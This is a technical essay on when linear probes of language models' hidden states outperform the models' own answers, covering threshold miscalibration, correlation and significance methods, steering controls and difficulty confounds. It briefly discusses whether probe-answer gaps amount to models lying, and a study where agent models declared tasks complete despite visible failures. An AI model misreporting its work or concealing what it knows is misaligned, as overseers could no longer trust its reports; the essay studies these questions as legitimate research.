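Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a real model in this situation. They started with 600 short logical arguments, built from 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single change of meaning. In 527 cases the change reversed the conclusion from positive to negative or vice versa. The prompt gave the premises and the conclusion, asked whether the conclusion followed, and told the model to answer with exactly one word, YES or NO.

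Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 trials. Its accuracy was therefore exactly 50%, and its answers carried no information about which conclusions were valid.

A linear probe on its hidden states could tell the difference. Villuri and colleagues tested the probe on each of the 30 logical structures in turn, after training it on the other 29. They chose the layer using only the training structures, and it was layer 18 every time. The probe's AUC was 0.964. A baseline that measured word overlap between conclusion and premises reached 0.759, so wording could explain part of the probe's success. A probe given the conclusion without its premises also did well. But the full probe reached 0.897 when the false conclusions used essentially the same words as the true ones.

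Next, they checked the margin between the model's own YES and NO logits, which needs no training or labels. It ranked the trials with an AUC of 0.887, so most of what the probe had found was available in those two logits. The model still answered YES on all 1,200 trials because none of the margins was negative, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

If the threshold is the main problem, moving it should correct most of the wrong answers. Villuri and colleagues fitted one number, the margin above which to answer YES, on 29 structures and applied it to the remaining one. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and requires no labelled examples, but it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

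The remaining difference between the margin and the probe comes from the direction along which each measures a hidden state. Both take a weighted sum, but the model's output layer fixes the margin's weights, while the probe's are fitted to the task. Relative to their spread, valid and invalid conclusions were 75% as far apart along the margin's direction as along the probe's.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect as moving the threshold. The average margin fell to 0.01 standard deviations above zero and accuracy rose to 82%, while the AUC barely changed (from 0.880 to 0.893 on the trials used for this comparison). Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90%, higher than at any threshold, so reasoning probably also added some computation.

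A common way to estimate a model's bias is to run the prompt with placeholder text instead of a real question, but here that raised accuracy only to 56%. A threshold fitted to one wording of the prompt worked less well for other wordings, with accuracies between 63% and 83%.

### Larger models and other prompts

The same experiment on larger models of the same family gave these results:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
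|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced-choice accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

By 4B, the threshold is nearly in the right place and the probe's advantage over the margin has shrunk to about 0.01. The 8B model is slightly more accurate than the 4B model under forced choice, but it scores lower on free-form accuracy, where 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Correlating probe scores with free-form accuracy across these models would therefore partly measure how well each model follows the instruction to answer in one word.

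The probe still added some information at 4B. On the 82 trials this model got wrong, a probe trained on other structures gave the right verdict 63% of the time.

Villuri and colleagues tested whether prompts change the ranking or only the threshold. They used five models from three families, with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options, giving 120 configurations. In 90 of these, the labels were meaningful words, such as YES and NO. Across those 90, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero in either direction, with a Spearman correlation of −0.93. (Spearman correlation compares rank orders, and −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as the distance grew.) When the average was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance.

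Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because accuracy on a balanced test has to be 50% if every margin is positive, however good the ranking is. The ranking changed little from prompt to prompt, which is more informative. Within each model, accuracy varied two to eight times as much as the margin's AUC did.

The other 30 configurations used arbitrary labels, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, which means it separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but ranked them in reverse. Moving the threshold can't fix a reversed ranking, and accuracy stayed at about 50% after the correction.

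### Three reasons for an uninformative answer

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three cases:

| Case | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | The logits rank the trials well, but the threshold is in the wrong place |
| Misaligned | Near 0.5 | High | The hidden states encode the verdict, but the output direction misses it |
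| Absent | Low | Low | A linear probe finds no verdict to recover |

They predict that a fitted threshold will fix the first case, that only access to the hidden states will help in the second, and that nothing will help in the third. As with any low probe score, "absent" means only that this kind of probe did not find the answer.

A maze task tested whether the method would find hidden answers where there were none. The prompt described an ant moving on a grid ("move 3 units left; move 2 units up") and proposed a final position. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path of similar length, so the position alone did not show whether it was correct. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, close to the "absent" case.

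On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The margin therefore captured less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, compared with most of it on the logical arguments. Villuri and colleagues describe the maze result as a smaller version of the one on arguments, but this difference puts the short mazes closer to the "misaligned" case. It also counts against the general claim that most of what a probe finds is already in the logits. A larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, was closer to the "miscalibrated" case. Its margin had an AUC of 0.799, and a fitted threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

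### What makes the comparison fair

Probes had been outscoring models' answers for some years before this. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both now old models. On a set of true and false statements, GPT-J's own probabilities gave the right label 50.4% of the time, and a probe gave it 71.0% of the time. On a set of yes/no questions, the scores were almost equal, at 61.8% and 62.5%. Liu and colleagues found that most disagreements arose when the probe, the answer or both were uncertain. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong were rare, except on the true/false statements, which makes it harder to interpret such differences as a kind of lying, as some researchers had.

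They also identified the main problem with the comparison, which is that the probe learns from many labelled examples while the prompt gives the model none. When they trained GPT-2 XL on correct answers, the trained model beat a probe of the original model by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets, but the probe was 1.7 points ahead on the third.

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) shows how much a fairer comparison can change the result. The models generate human movement in many small steps, and at each step they produce an estimate of the finished motion. Probes on their layers seemed to predict balance and flight better than that estimate did. Ghorbani then applied conditional probing with the estimate as the baseline, taking equal care over the predictor given only the estimate and the one also given a layer's activations.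 For balance and flight, adding the layer gained at most 0.01, and a positive control showed that the test could detect a gain of that size. The one clear exception was how fast jumping bodies fall, where the layers of one model added about 0.08 to R², the share of variation explained, early in the process. Too little training data could reverse the comparison, as it had in Ghorbani's pilot study.

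For a language model, the equivalent baseline is a predictor trained on the logits of the candidate answers, with the same labels and split as the probe. Researchers have to state which logits they count as output. A vocabulary usually has far more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions, so the full set of logits normally determines the final hidden state. A linear probe on all the logits could therefore find anything that a linear probe on that state could, and information in the last layer can be hidden only from the few logits that the researchers chose to examine.

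The question format shouldn't favour one answer either. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests models on sensor data from industrial machines, shuffles the option letters in its multiple-choice questions. A probe detected whether a fault was present with 83% accuracy, while the model's answers leaned towards reporting a fault, as they would if its threshold for reporting one were too low.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model chooses. The second probe was more accurate, often above 90%, so the model's choice is easier to predict from the hidden states than the right answer is.

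### The case for hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when some score computed from its internals ranks answers better than every score computed from its output probabilities. On about 1,700 factual questions, they compared a linear probe with the three output scores in the Volvo example. The probe had the highest *K* for all three models and all four types of question. On average, its *K* was 40% higher than that of the best output score (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

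A single misplaced threshold can't explain this result, because *K* compares answers to the same question, and adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves *K* unchanged. But the scores may be biased differently for each answer. A long or unusual name gets a low probability even when the model treats it as correct, and adjusting for length removes only part of this bias. The researchers also trained the probe on 2,000 questions, while they didn't train the output scores or optimise their prompts. Their definition requires that no way of using the output could match the probe, but their evidence shows only that a trained probe ranks answers better than three common ways of using the output.

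The gap is also hard to exploit. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. When the probe chose among the answers the model did produce, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had found larger gains in some groups of questions. They sampled 30 answers per question and used a correctness probe to choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups, including questions the model usually got wrong, but barely changed on questions it usually got right. The groups are defined by the model's own answers, so its ordinary accuracy on the questions it usually gets wrong is almost bound to be low, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Still, the probe often picked the right answer from mostly wrong ones, so its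 signal reflects more than the question's difficulty. It is less certain that this signal is available only from the hidden states, because in Villuri and colleagues' test on freely written answers, features of the visible text predicted correctness as well as probes did.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports a gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy that a new threshold doesn't close. The test questions contradict common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer and then asking about cause and effect. On 80 such items, a probe trained only on ordinary items recovered the answer that the text supports with at least 96.9% accuracy in each of eight models, while the models' own Yes/No answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. Adjusting the scale and offset of the output scores changed little. Applying the output layer directly to the intermediate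 hidden states gave only 50% to 58% accuracy.

A different format did help. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.263 with a plain Yes/No question and 0.988 when it had to choose between two arrows, labelled A and B, showing the direction of cause. The relevant information can therefore reach the output without access to the hidden states, contrary to what Villuri and colleagues predict for cases that a threshold can't repair. In Villuri and colleagues' own study, however, arbitrary letter labels reversed the 4B model's answers. The results may differ because Ding and Zhang's options state which causal direction each letter stands for.

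Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their labels are partly confounded with the form of the question, so the probe may partly be detecting wording. A probe trained on one template also averaged only 67% on others. They built six stricter families of questions to separate direct causes from mere association, and on these both the probe and the stated answers of a 14-billion-parameter model were perfect. This supports the claim that a causal direction can be decoded, but it gives no evidence that models answer wrongly when the direction is decodable, because this model made no errors.

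Khoshnoodi and Bargal looked for the loss at the output layer, the last place it could occur. Their video clips show an action repeated between 1 and 20 times, and the model has to give the number. They trained a linear probe to predict this number from the final hidden state, which the output layer turns into logits. For Cosmos-Reason2-8B, the average error was 3.91 repetitions for the model's answers and 2.49 for the probe's. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average errors were 7.88 and 3.05.

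Always answering "ten" would have given an average error of 5, so Qwen3-VL's answers were worse than a constant guess. Its number-word scores were skewed towards "fifteen" whatever the video showed. The probe had the advantage of 1,000 labelled clips, from which it could learn that counts run evenly from 1 to 20, but that knowledge alone would not get its error below 5. Clip length does not explain the probe's success either, because on artificial clips that all lasted four seconds, its average error was 0.59, compared with 7.77 for Qwen3-VL's answers.

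This is strong evidence that the state from which the model produces its answer contains the count in a linearly readable form. It is still unclear what the output layer does with the count. If the logits for the number words rank the counts sensibly after removing a fixed preference for "fifteen", this is the YES problem again with twenty answers instead of two, and fitting one offset per word would correct much of it. If they don't, the output direction is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) leaves the same question open for text. On trials where a model reported the wrong value, a probe on the last layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

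The clearest case of misalignment comes from models that choose the next action for software agents. In *Claim Laundering*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave such models a phone screen and a record that listed the last step as successful. Sometimes the screen showed that the step had failed. The models' own scores for declaring the task complete had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.61, so no threshold could have made their decisions reliable. Probes on the hidden states had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.79 on unseen apps.

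Probes scored perfectly on two other tasks, one in a simulated household and one in an online shop, but so did a classifier that saw only the text. On the phone screens, the text classifier scored 0.59 across all the trials, while the probes scored 0.77 to 0.80. Unlike the models' own scores, the probes again used labels, but ten labelled phone episodes were enough for a probe to beat the model's score.

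## Correlating probe scores with answers, question by question

A probe and a model can both do well on average while doing well on different questions. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, picked the grammatical sentence from a pair either by a probe's score or by which sentence the model assigned higher probability. In nearly all of their 25 models, the probe was better on some kinds of grammatical error and the probabilities were better on others. Researchers therefore need both scores for every question to find out whether a good representation goes with a right answer.

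### From two scores to one correlation

For the spatial questions, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Train the probe on scenes that play no part in the steps below.
2. Give the model a new description and question. Save the hidden states and record the answer margin from the same run.
3. Compute the probe's error on the fact that the question asks about. For logistic regression, this can be −log P(correct label).
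4. Group questions of equal complexity, such as those about scenes with the same number of objects and relations. Rank both scores within each group.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two sets of ranks. If better representations go with better answers, it will be negative.
6. Draw whole scenes at random, with replacement, until there are as many as before, and recompute the correlation. After a thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results give a confidence interval.

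The probe score and the answer should come from the same run, because answers depend heavily on the prompt. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B got 38.6% of the questions in a maths benchmark right with a standard prompt and 83.3% when prompted to reason first. A probe score taken under one prompt could poorly predict answers given under the other.

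Ranking within groups matters because long scenes are harder for both the probe and the model. Take six invented questions:

| | Short scenes | Long scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe error | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Answer margin | 4, 6, 5 | 1, 3, 2 |

Among scenes of equal length, larger probe errors go with slightly *better* answers, with a correlation of +0.5 in each group. Across all six scenes, the correlation is −0.66, which could be mistaken for good evidence that probe errors go with worse answers.

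The last step draws whole scenes because questions about the same scene aren't independent. Suppose there are 500 questions, ten about each of 50 scenes, and half of the variation in each score lies between scenes. For estimating a correlation, these are only as informative as about 150 independent questions. Resampling individual questions would treat all 500 as independent and make the interval too narrow.

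Neuroscientists have used a similar method, called distance-to-bound, to link brain activity to behaviour. In experiments described in *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics*, people judged as quickly as possible whether a pictured object was animate. The researchers measured how far the brain activity for each object lay from a classifier's boundary between animate and inanimate, and predicted faster responses for objects further from it. The equivalent distance for a linear probe is (*w*·*h* + *b*)/‖*w*‖, with the sign chosen so that it is positive when *h* is on the correct side of the boundary.

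### One answer per model, not one per layer

A probe's scores at different layers can't be correlated with the model's accuracy, because the model gives one answer to each question, not one per layer. Its accuracy is therefore the same for every layer, and a correlation with a constant is undefined. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained probes at every layer to predict the correct option in a science quiz. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's accuracy rose through the middle and later layers until it was 69 points above that of always guessing the most common letter. The model's own accuracy on the quiz was 94.7%, whichever layer the probe read. Wang and colleagues don't attempt a correlation across layers, and they describe their results as associations.

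The question-level correlation and the effect of an intervention both involve the model's behaviour, and both do vary by layer. The correlation varies because each layer's probe makes its largest errors on different questions. The effect of an intervention varies because a researcher can edit the hidden state at any layer and measure how much the answer changes. *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization* measured a similar correlation across time instead of layers. Distances from the decision boundary began to correlate with reaction times when decoding accuracy peaked, and the correlation then broadly rose and fell with decoding accuracy.

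Plotting the probe's score and the question-level correlation by layer can show whether a fact is most closely tied to answers in the layers where it is easiest to decode. But both curves change smoothly from layer to layer, so two peaks in the middle of the network could easily coincide by chance.

### The polar probe

Diego-Simón and colleagues ran this kind of test on descriptions like the one of the dog, the cat and the table. Their probe recovers relations from both distances and directions, because distance alone cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". It extends an earlier probe for grammar from *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024).

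For objects *i* and *j* with hidden states *hᵢ* and *hⱼ*, the probe uses a learned matrix *B* to compute their difference in a smaller space:

δᵢⱼ = *B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)

The length of δᵢⱼ should reflect how many relations separate the two objects. The dog is one step from the cat, and the cat is one step from the table, so the dog and the table are two steps apart. Diego-Simón and colleagues call this half of the score "existence", because directly related objects should be closest. For the other half, "type", the probe learns one prototype direction *pᵣ* for each relation *r*. The difference between the dog and the cat should point along the prototype for "left of", and swapping the two objects should reverse its direction.

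Training adjusts *B* and the prototypes to minimise two losses together:

*L*ₛ = average over scenes of [1 − ρ(probe distances, true distances)]

*L*ₐ = average over related pairs and relation types of [cos(δᵢⱼ, *pᵣ*) − *M*ᵢⱼᵣ]²

total loss = *L*ₛ + 5*L*ₐ

Here ρ is a smoothed version of the Spearman correlation, so only the order of the distances matters. *M*ᵢⱼᵣ is 1 if relation *r* holds from *i* to *j*, −1 if it holds from *j* to *i*, and 0 otherwise.

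The descriptions come from five domains:

| Domain | Example | Fits a flat space? |
|---|---|---|
| Order of variables | *x* is greater than *z* | Yes |
| Spatial layout | The ball is left of the plane | Yes |
| Social roles | The pilot follows the teacher | Yes |
| Family tree | Joseph is the father of James | No |
| Metro map | The mall is one stop after the lake on line A | No |

Adding arrows can't fully represent the relations in a family tree, because their order matters. A mother's father and a father's mother are different people, but adding two arrows in either order leads to the same point. On a metro map, distance is measured along the lines, so two stations can be close in a straight line but many stops apart. The probe can therefore be accurate only locally in these two domains.

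Objects mentioned close together in a description are usually related, so a probe could do well by measuring distance in the text. To prevent this, Diego-Simón and colleagues randomised the order of the sentences and of the objects within them. They also listed all the objects in a fixed order after the description and read the hidden states from that list, since the model had already processed every relation by then.

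They trained a separate probe for each layer and domain on 30 scenes, each described in 20 ways, and tested it on 50 new scenes. These tests gave the peak scores in Llama 3 of about 0.80 for existence and 0.50 to 0.70 for type.

The higher score for existence may reflect a higher maximum score rather than a better representation in the model. Both scores are rank correlations between a probe's outputs, which almost never tie, and the true values, which contain many ties, so even a perfect ordering scores below 1. For five objects in a row, the maximum is about 0.95 for existence but about 0.70 for type, because most entries in the table of types are zero. A type score of 0.60 could therefore be close to the best possible.

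Some of the type scores may also reflect surface cues. In family trees, type was fairly easy to decode in the early layers, and Diego-Simón and colleagues suspect that the names reveal who can be a mother or a father. When they left the hidden states unmapped and trained only the prototypes, type scores remained high for family trees and spatial layouts but fell to near chance in the other three domains. Existence scores were close to chance in all five.

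The probe usually had 512 output dimensions, so for hidden states of 4,096 numbers *B* contains about two million weights, far more than 30 scenes could determine. New scenes built from the same 13 names are a weak test of such a probe, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested it on new wordings for the relations and on new names. The new wordings lowered its scores modestly and the new names lowered them much more, but all the scores stayed well above the random baseline. About 32 dimensions were enough for most of the probe's performance, and two were enough to decode relation types in the order of variables.

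Scores rose gradually over nine stages of OLMo-7B's training. They also rose with model size in the Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with probe size held fixed. Untrained Pythia models stayed close to chance at every size, so wider hidden states alone don't explain the improvement.

### Errors in type, but not in existence, go with worse answers

Diego-Simón and colleagues ran a behavioural test on 500 scenes, with questions such as which variable is immediately greater than *y*. At each layer, they correlated the probe's error with the logit of the correct answer. Larger type errors were associated with lower logits. Existence errors showed no such correlation, although existence had the higher decoding score.

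The result appears in the appendix, where only half of the polar representation correlates with the model's ability to answer. The abstract makes the broader claim that "the quality of the polar representation" correlates with this ability. The study plots the correlations by layer but doesn't give their values in the text or mention any correction for testing many layers.

One possible explanation is that the model finds the answer by looking in a particular direction from *y*, so distances matter little. Another is that existence errors vary too little between scenes to correlate with anything. The test may also have missed a weak correlation. If the true correlation were −0.05, a study with 500 questions would detect it only about one time in five.

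A significant result for type and a non-significant one for existence don't by themselves show that the two correlations differ. Showing that requires a direct test, which is easy to add to the resampling by computing both correlations in each resample and checking whether the interval for their difference excludes zero.

The answer score could also be better. Adding the same positive amount to every logit raises the correct answer's logit without changing the model's answer or probabilities. Some words may also get higher logits than others whatever the scene. Using the answer margin would remove the first problem, and comparing questions with the same correct word would deal with the second.

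Finally, they normalised the probe errors within each scene but not the logits. Complexity therefore still adds noise to the logits, which can hide a real correlation. In the six invented questions above, ranking only the errors within groups gives a correlation of 0.24, about half of the 0.5 when both scores are ranked that way. The link between type errors and answers could therefore be stronger than they measured.

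### How many questions a study needs

The sampling error of a correlation *r* is easiest to calculate after Fisher's transformation:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]

With *n* independent questions, *z* has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the 5% level, a study needs

*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84)/*z*]² + 3

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The formula is approximate for both kinds of correlation, and NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* notes this for Spearman correlations.

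| True correlation | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 |
| 0.125 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.3 | 85 |

The polar probe study could thus reliably detect correlations of about 0.125 or more in either direction. A correlation that small would be of little use for predicting individual answers. If it were −0.125, about 54% of the questions with probe errors below the median would have logits above the median, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Whether the link is strong enough to matter in practice depends on the size of the correlation, which a p-value doesn't give.

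Noise in either score also weakens the observed correlation. If half of the variation in probe errors and 80% of the variation in margins is reproducible, a true correlation of 0.3 will appear as about 0.3 × √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.19. Describing each scene in several ways and averaging each score across the descriptions would reduce the noise without requiring new scenes.

### Sixty-four chances to find something

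Llama 3 has 32 layers, so testing two kinds of error at each layer takes 64 tests. If no real correlation existed, about three of them (64 × 0.05 = 3.2) would still be significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 96%.

Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their tests aren't independent. The expected number of false positives is still 3.2, but they tend to occur in adjacent layers. Most studies would have none, and an unlucky one might have ten in a row. A band of significant middle layers is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the tests were independent.

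The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 64 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.0008, and the smallest correlation that 500 questions can reliably detect rises from 0.125 to about 0.19. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no greater than 0.05 × rank/64, and accepts that result and all those before it. The tenth smallest, for example, has to be no greater than 0.0078. This procedure aims to keep false positives to 5% of the accepted results on average, rather than to avoid them entirely.

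A permutation test makes better use of the similarity between layers:

1. Shuffle the answer scores among questions of equal complexity.
2. Recompute all 64 correlations and keep the largest, ignoring its sign.
3. Repeat a thousand times.
4. Count a real correlation as significant only if it is larger than 95% of these maxima.

Each shuffle gives a question the same new answer score at every layer, which preserves the correlations between layers. If neighbouring layers are nearly identical, the threshold will be much lower than Bonferroni's.

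A researcher can also avoid most of the problem by using half of the questions to choose the layer and kind of error, then running a single test on the other half. But with 250 questions left, that test can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.18 or more, so splitting the questions has little advantage over Bonferroni's correction here.

Li and Kim check for the remaining noise by also running their probes at the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where there is no error to detect. Accuracy there differed from that of probes with shuffled labels by at most 2.6 points. They then required a margin of five points at other positions, in addition to a corrected significance test. A polar probe study could likewise compute the question-level correlation at tokens before the relevant relation, where any correlation must have a cause other than that relation.

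### Which property, and which token

A correlation between type errors and answers might reflect how well the model processed the scene in general. To test this, a researcher can compare the probe for the property in the question with probes for other properties. For the question "What is left of the cat?", errors about "left of" should predict the answer better than errors about "above".

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) made this comparison for models' ratings of their own states, which have no correct answers but pose the same statistical problem. Eight models each held 100 conversations of ten turns. At every turn, the researchers asked for ratings from 0 to 9, such as how happy the model was, and compared each with a probe for the same state. Their regression gave each conversation its own starting level and trend, and their bootstrap resampled whole conversation topics. The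 rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only nine of the 32 combinations of model and state. Comparing each rating only with its own probe would have made the associations look much more specific than they were.

The choice of token also mattered. Among the combinations with a significant positive association, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings when applied to the response before the question, and 13.6% when applied to the token from which the model produced its rating. A higher correlation at that token is less informative, though, because the probe may be detecting an answer the model has already chosen.

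A representation read too early can look better than the one the model has when it answers. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and showed models long walks from word to neighbouring word. Distances between the words' hidden states came to match distances on the grid. The models could continue a walk that appeared in their own reply, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply. The hidden states matched the grid about equally well in both cases, so the match could not explain the difference in accuracy.

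In a harder task, the models also had to infer a rule such as "go two steps down" from examples and apply it to a new word. They mostly failed, although some did much better when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. The words' hidden states reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than in the walk. A probe applied only to the walk would have missed this loss.

Sometimes a probe makes too few errors for them to predict a model's wrong answers. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) tested seven models that take images and text, on questions they got wrong after an extra spatial option was added to the choices. A probe on the last token still identified the true relation with 99.8% accuracy. With a blank image, its accuracy fell to 13.7%, below chance, so the prompt alone did not reveal the answer. On these questions, the models must be failing in how they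 use the relation, since a probe can decode it.

*Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that vision-language models encode which items are connected equally well whether or not they answer correctly. But its "correct" and "false" accuracies group the questions by whether the right answer is positive or negative, not by whether the model answered correctly, so comparing them can't support this conclusion.

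### Steering along the probe's directions

To steer the model, Diego-Simón and colleagues converted a relation's prototype back into a direction in the model's own space, using the pseudoinverse *B*⁺, and added it to the hidden state of the correct answer's token:

*h* ← *h* + α*sB*⁺*pᵣ*

Here α sets the strength, and *s* is +1 or −1. In the middle layers, edits in the positive direction reliably raised the probability of the correct answer, and edits in the negative direction lowered it. An edit that only damaged the hidden state would be unlikely to raise that probability, so this is some evidence that the model uses the direction.

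Comparing positive with negative edits is a weak control, however, because almost any direction that affects the answer will, for small edits, raise its probability one way and lower it the other. A random direction wouldn't get the sign right every time, so the consistency of the effect is more informative than its reversal. To show how unusual the size of the effect is, the study would need to compare it with the effects of random directions of the same length. Martorell and Bianchi used 20 of these in two of their models, and the probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 in only four of eight cases.

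Two further controls would test whether the effect depends on the relation. Adding the prototype for "above" should have little effect when the question is about "left of". Adding the "left of" prototype to the table's hidden state instead of the dog's should make "table" a more likely answer to "What is left of the cat?" If it doesn't, the original edit may only have made the model more likely to name "dog", whatever the question.

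Measuring how much each edit disturbs unrelated text would also help, because a stronger disturbance can look like a stronger effect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best direction for probing was never the best for steering. So even if steering along the polar probe's directions had only a weak effect, the model might still use the relation.

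## What else can make readable facts and right answers go together

If a probe's errors predict a model's wrong answers question by question, the model may be using the probed representation. But the same pattern can appear if some questions are harder than others or concern facts that were rarer in the training text. It can also come from cues in the wording, an answer the model has already selected, or the way researchers mark the answers.

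### Question difficulty

Because long, tangled descriptions are hard for both the probe and the model, a set that mixes easy and hard questions can produce a strong correlation even if the representation has no effect on the answers. Take two invented groups of equal size:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe error | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 50% |
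| Correlation within the group | 0 | 0 |

Pooling the easy and hard questions, and counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, gives a mean error of 0.4 and a mean accuracy of 0.7. Easy questions average 0.2 below the mean error and 0.2 above the mean accuracy, and hard questions do the reverse, so the covariance is −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04. The variance of the errors is 0.1² within the groups plus 0.2² between them, or 0.05. The variance of the answers is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

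*r* = −0.04 / √(0.05 × 0.21) ≈ −0.39

With 500 questions, this would be highly significant. The sign of trouble is that the correlation disappears within each group.

Difficulty rarely comes with such neat labels. Another check is to have the model attempt each question many times and compare its right and wrong attempts at the same question. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why this matters for correctness probes. AUROC compares pairs of one success and one failure. If λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same question, then

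AUROC(pooled) = λ AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) AUROC(between)

A score that depends only on the question is the same for every attempt at it, so its AUROC within questions is exactly 0.5. If the model attempts each question only once, λ is zero. In that case, even a very high AUROC can't show whether the probe detects how the attempt is going or only how hard the question is.

Bulut applied this to public data from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that had attempted 128 maths problems 256 times each. A probe on the hidden states of the first four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the 0.84 that an earlier study had reported for a similar probe. Its AUROC within problems was 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare. Bulut also scored each attempt using only the model's success rate on its other attempts at the same problem, which gave a pooled AUROC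 of 0.981.

A follow-up check did find some information about individual attempts, but the amount was small on average and concentrated in three of the 22 problems. In two of those, the successful attempts were four to six times as long as the failed ones.

A probe can estimate difficulty from a model's hidden states. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a probe's estimates still correlated with difficulty after controlling for the prompt's length and topic.

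Difficulty isn't always the whole explanation. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) probed a small model on the first 48 tokens of its reasoning about logic puzzles, using only attempts that had not stated an answer by then. The probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. On a second set of puzzles, Kirin added facts about the puzzle, such as proof length, to the baseline. The baseline then reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them raised the AUROC by 0.053 over the baseline alone, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

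But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe gave the right one the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. Difficulty can't explain this. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe did so 76% of the time when the wrong answer came sooner than the right one, but only 52% of the time otherwise, which is hardly better than guessing. It may have been detecting that the model was answering early. A simple classifier given only the words did about as well, so this information was also in the visible text.

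### How often the fact appeared in training

A model may both encode common facts better and recall them more reliably. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied this for relations such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the subject's hidden state ("Miles Davis") to the state from which the model produces the answer ("trumpet"). They then used the map to edit the subject's hidden state and measured "causality", which is how often the edit switched the model's answer to that of another subject, such as "guitar".

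In OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, causality correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and answer appeared together in training, and at 0.74 with the model's accuracy. If all the relationships were linear, frequency could fully account for the second correlation only if it correlated with accuracy at about 0.90, because 0.82 × 0.90 ≈ 0.74.

These are correlations across whole relations, so they don't show that frequency explains which individual questions the model gets right. There are also exceptions. OLMo-7B named the constellation a star belongs to with 84% accuracy, although causality was only 44% and each star appeared with its constellation about 21 times on average. The model must recall these facts in some way that the linear map doesn't capture.

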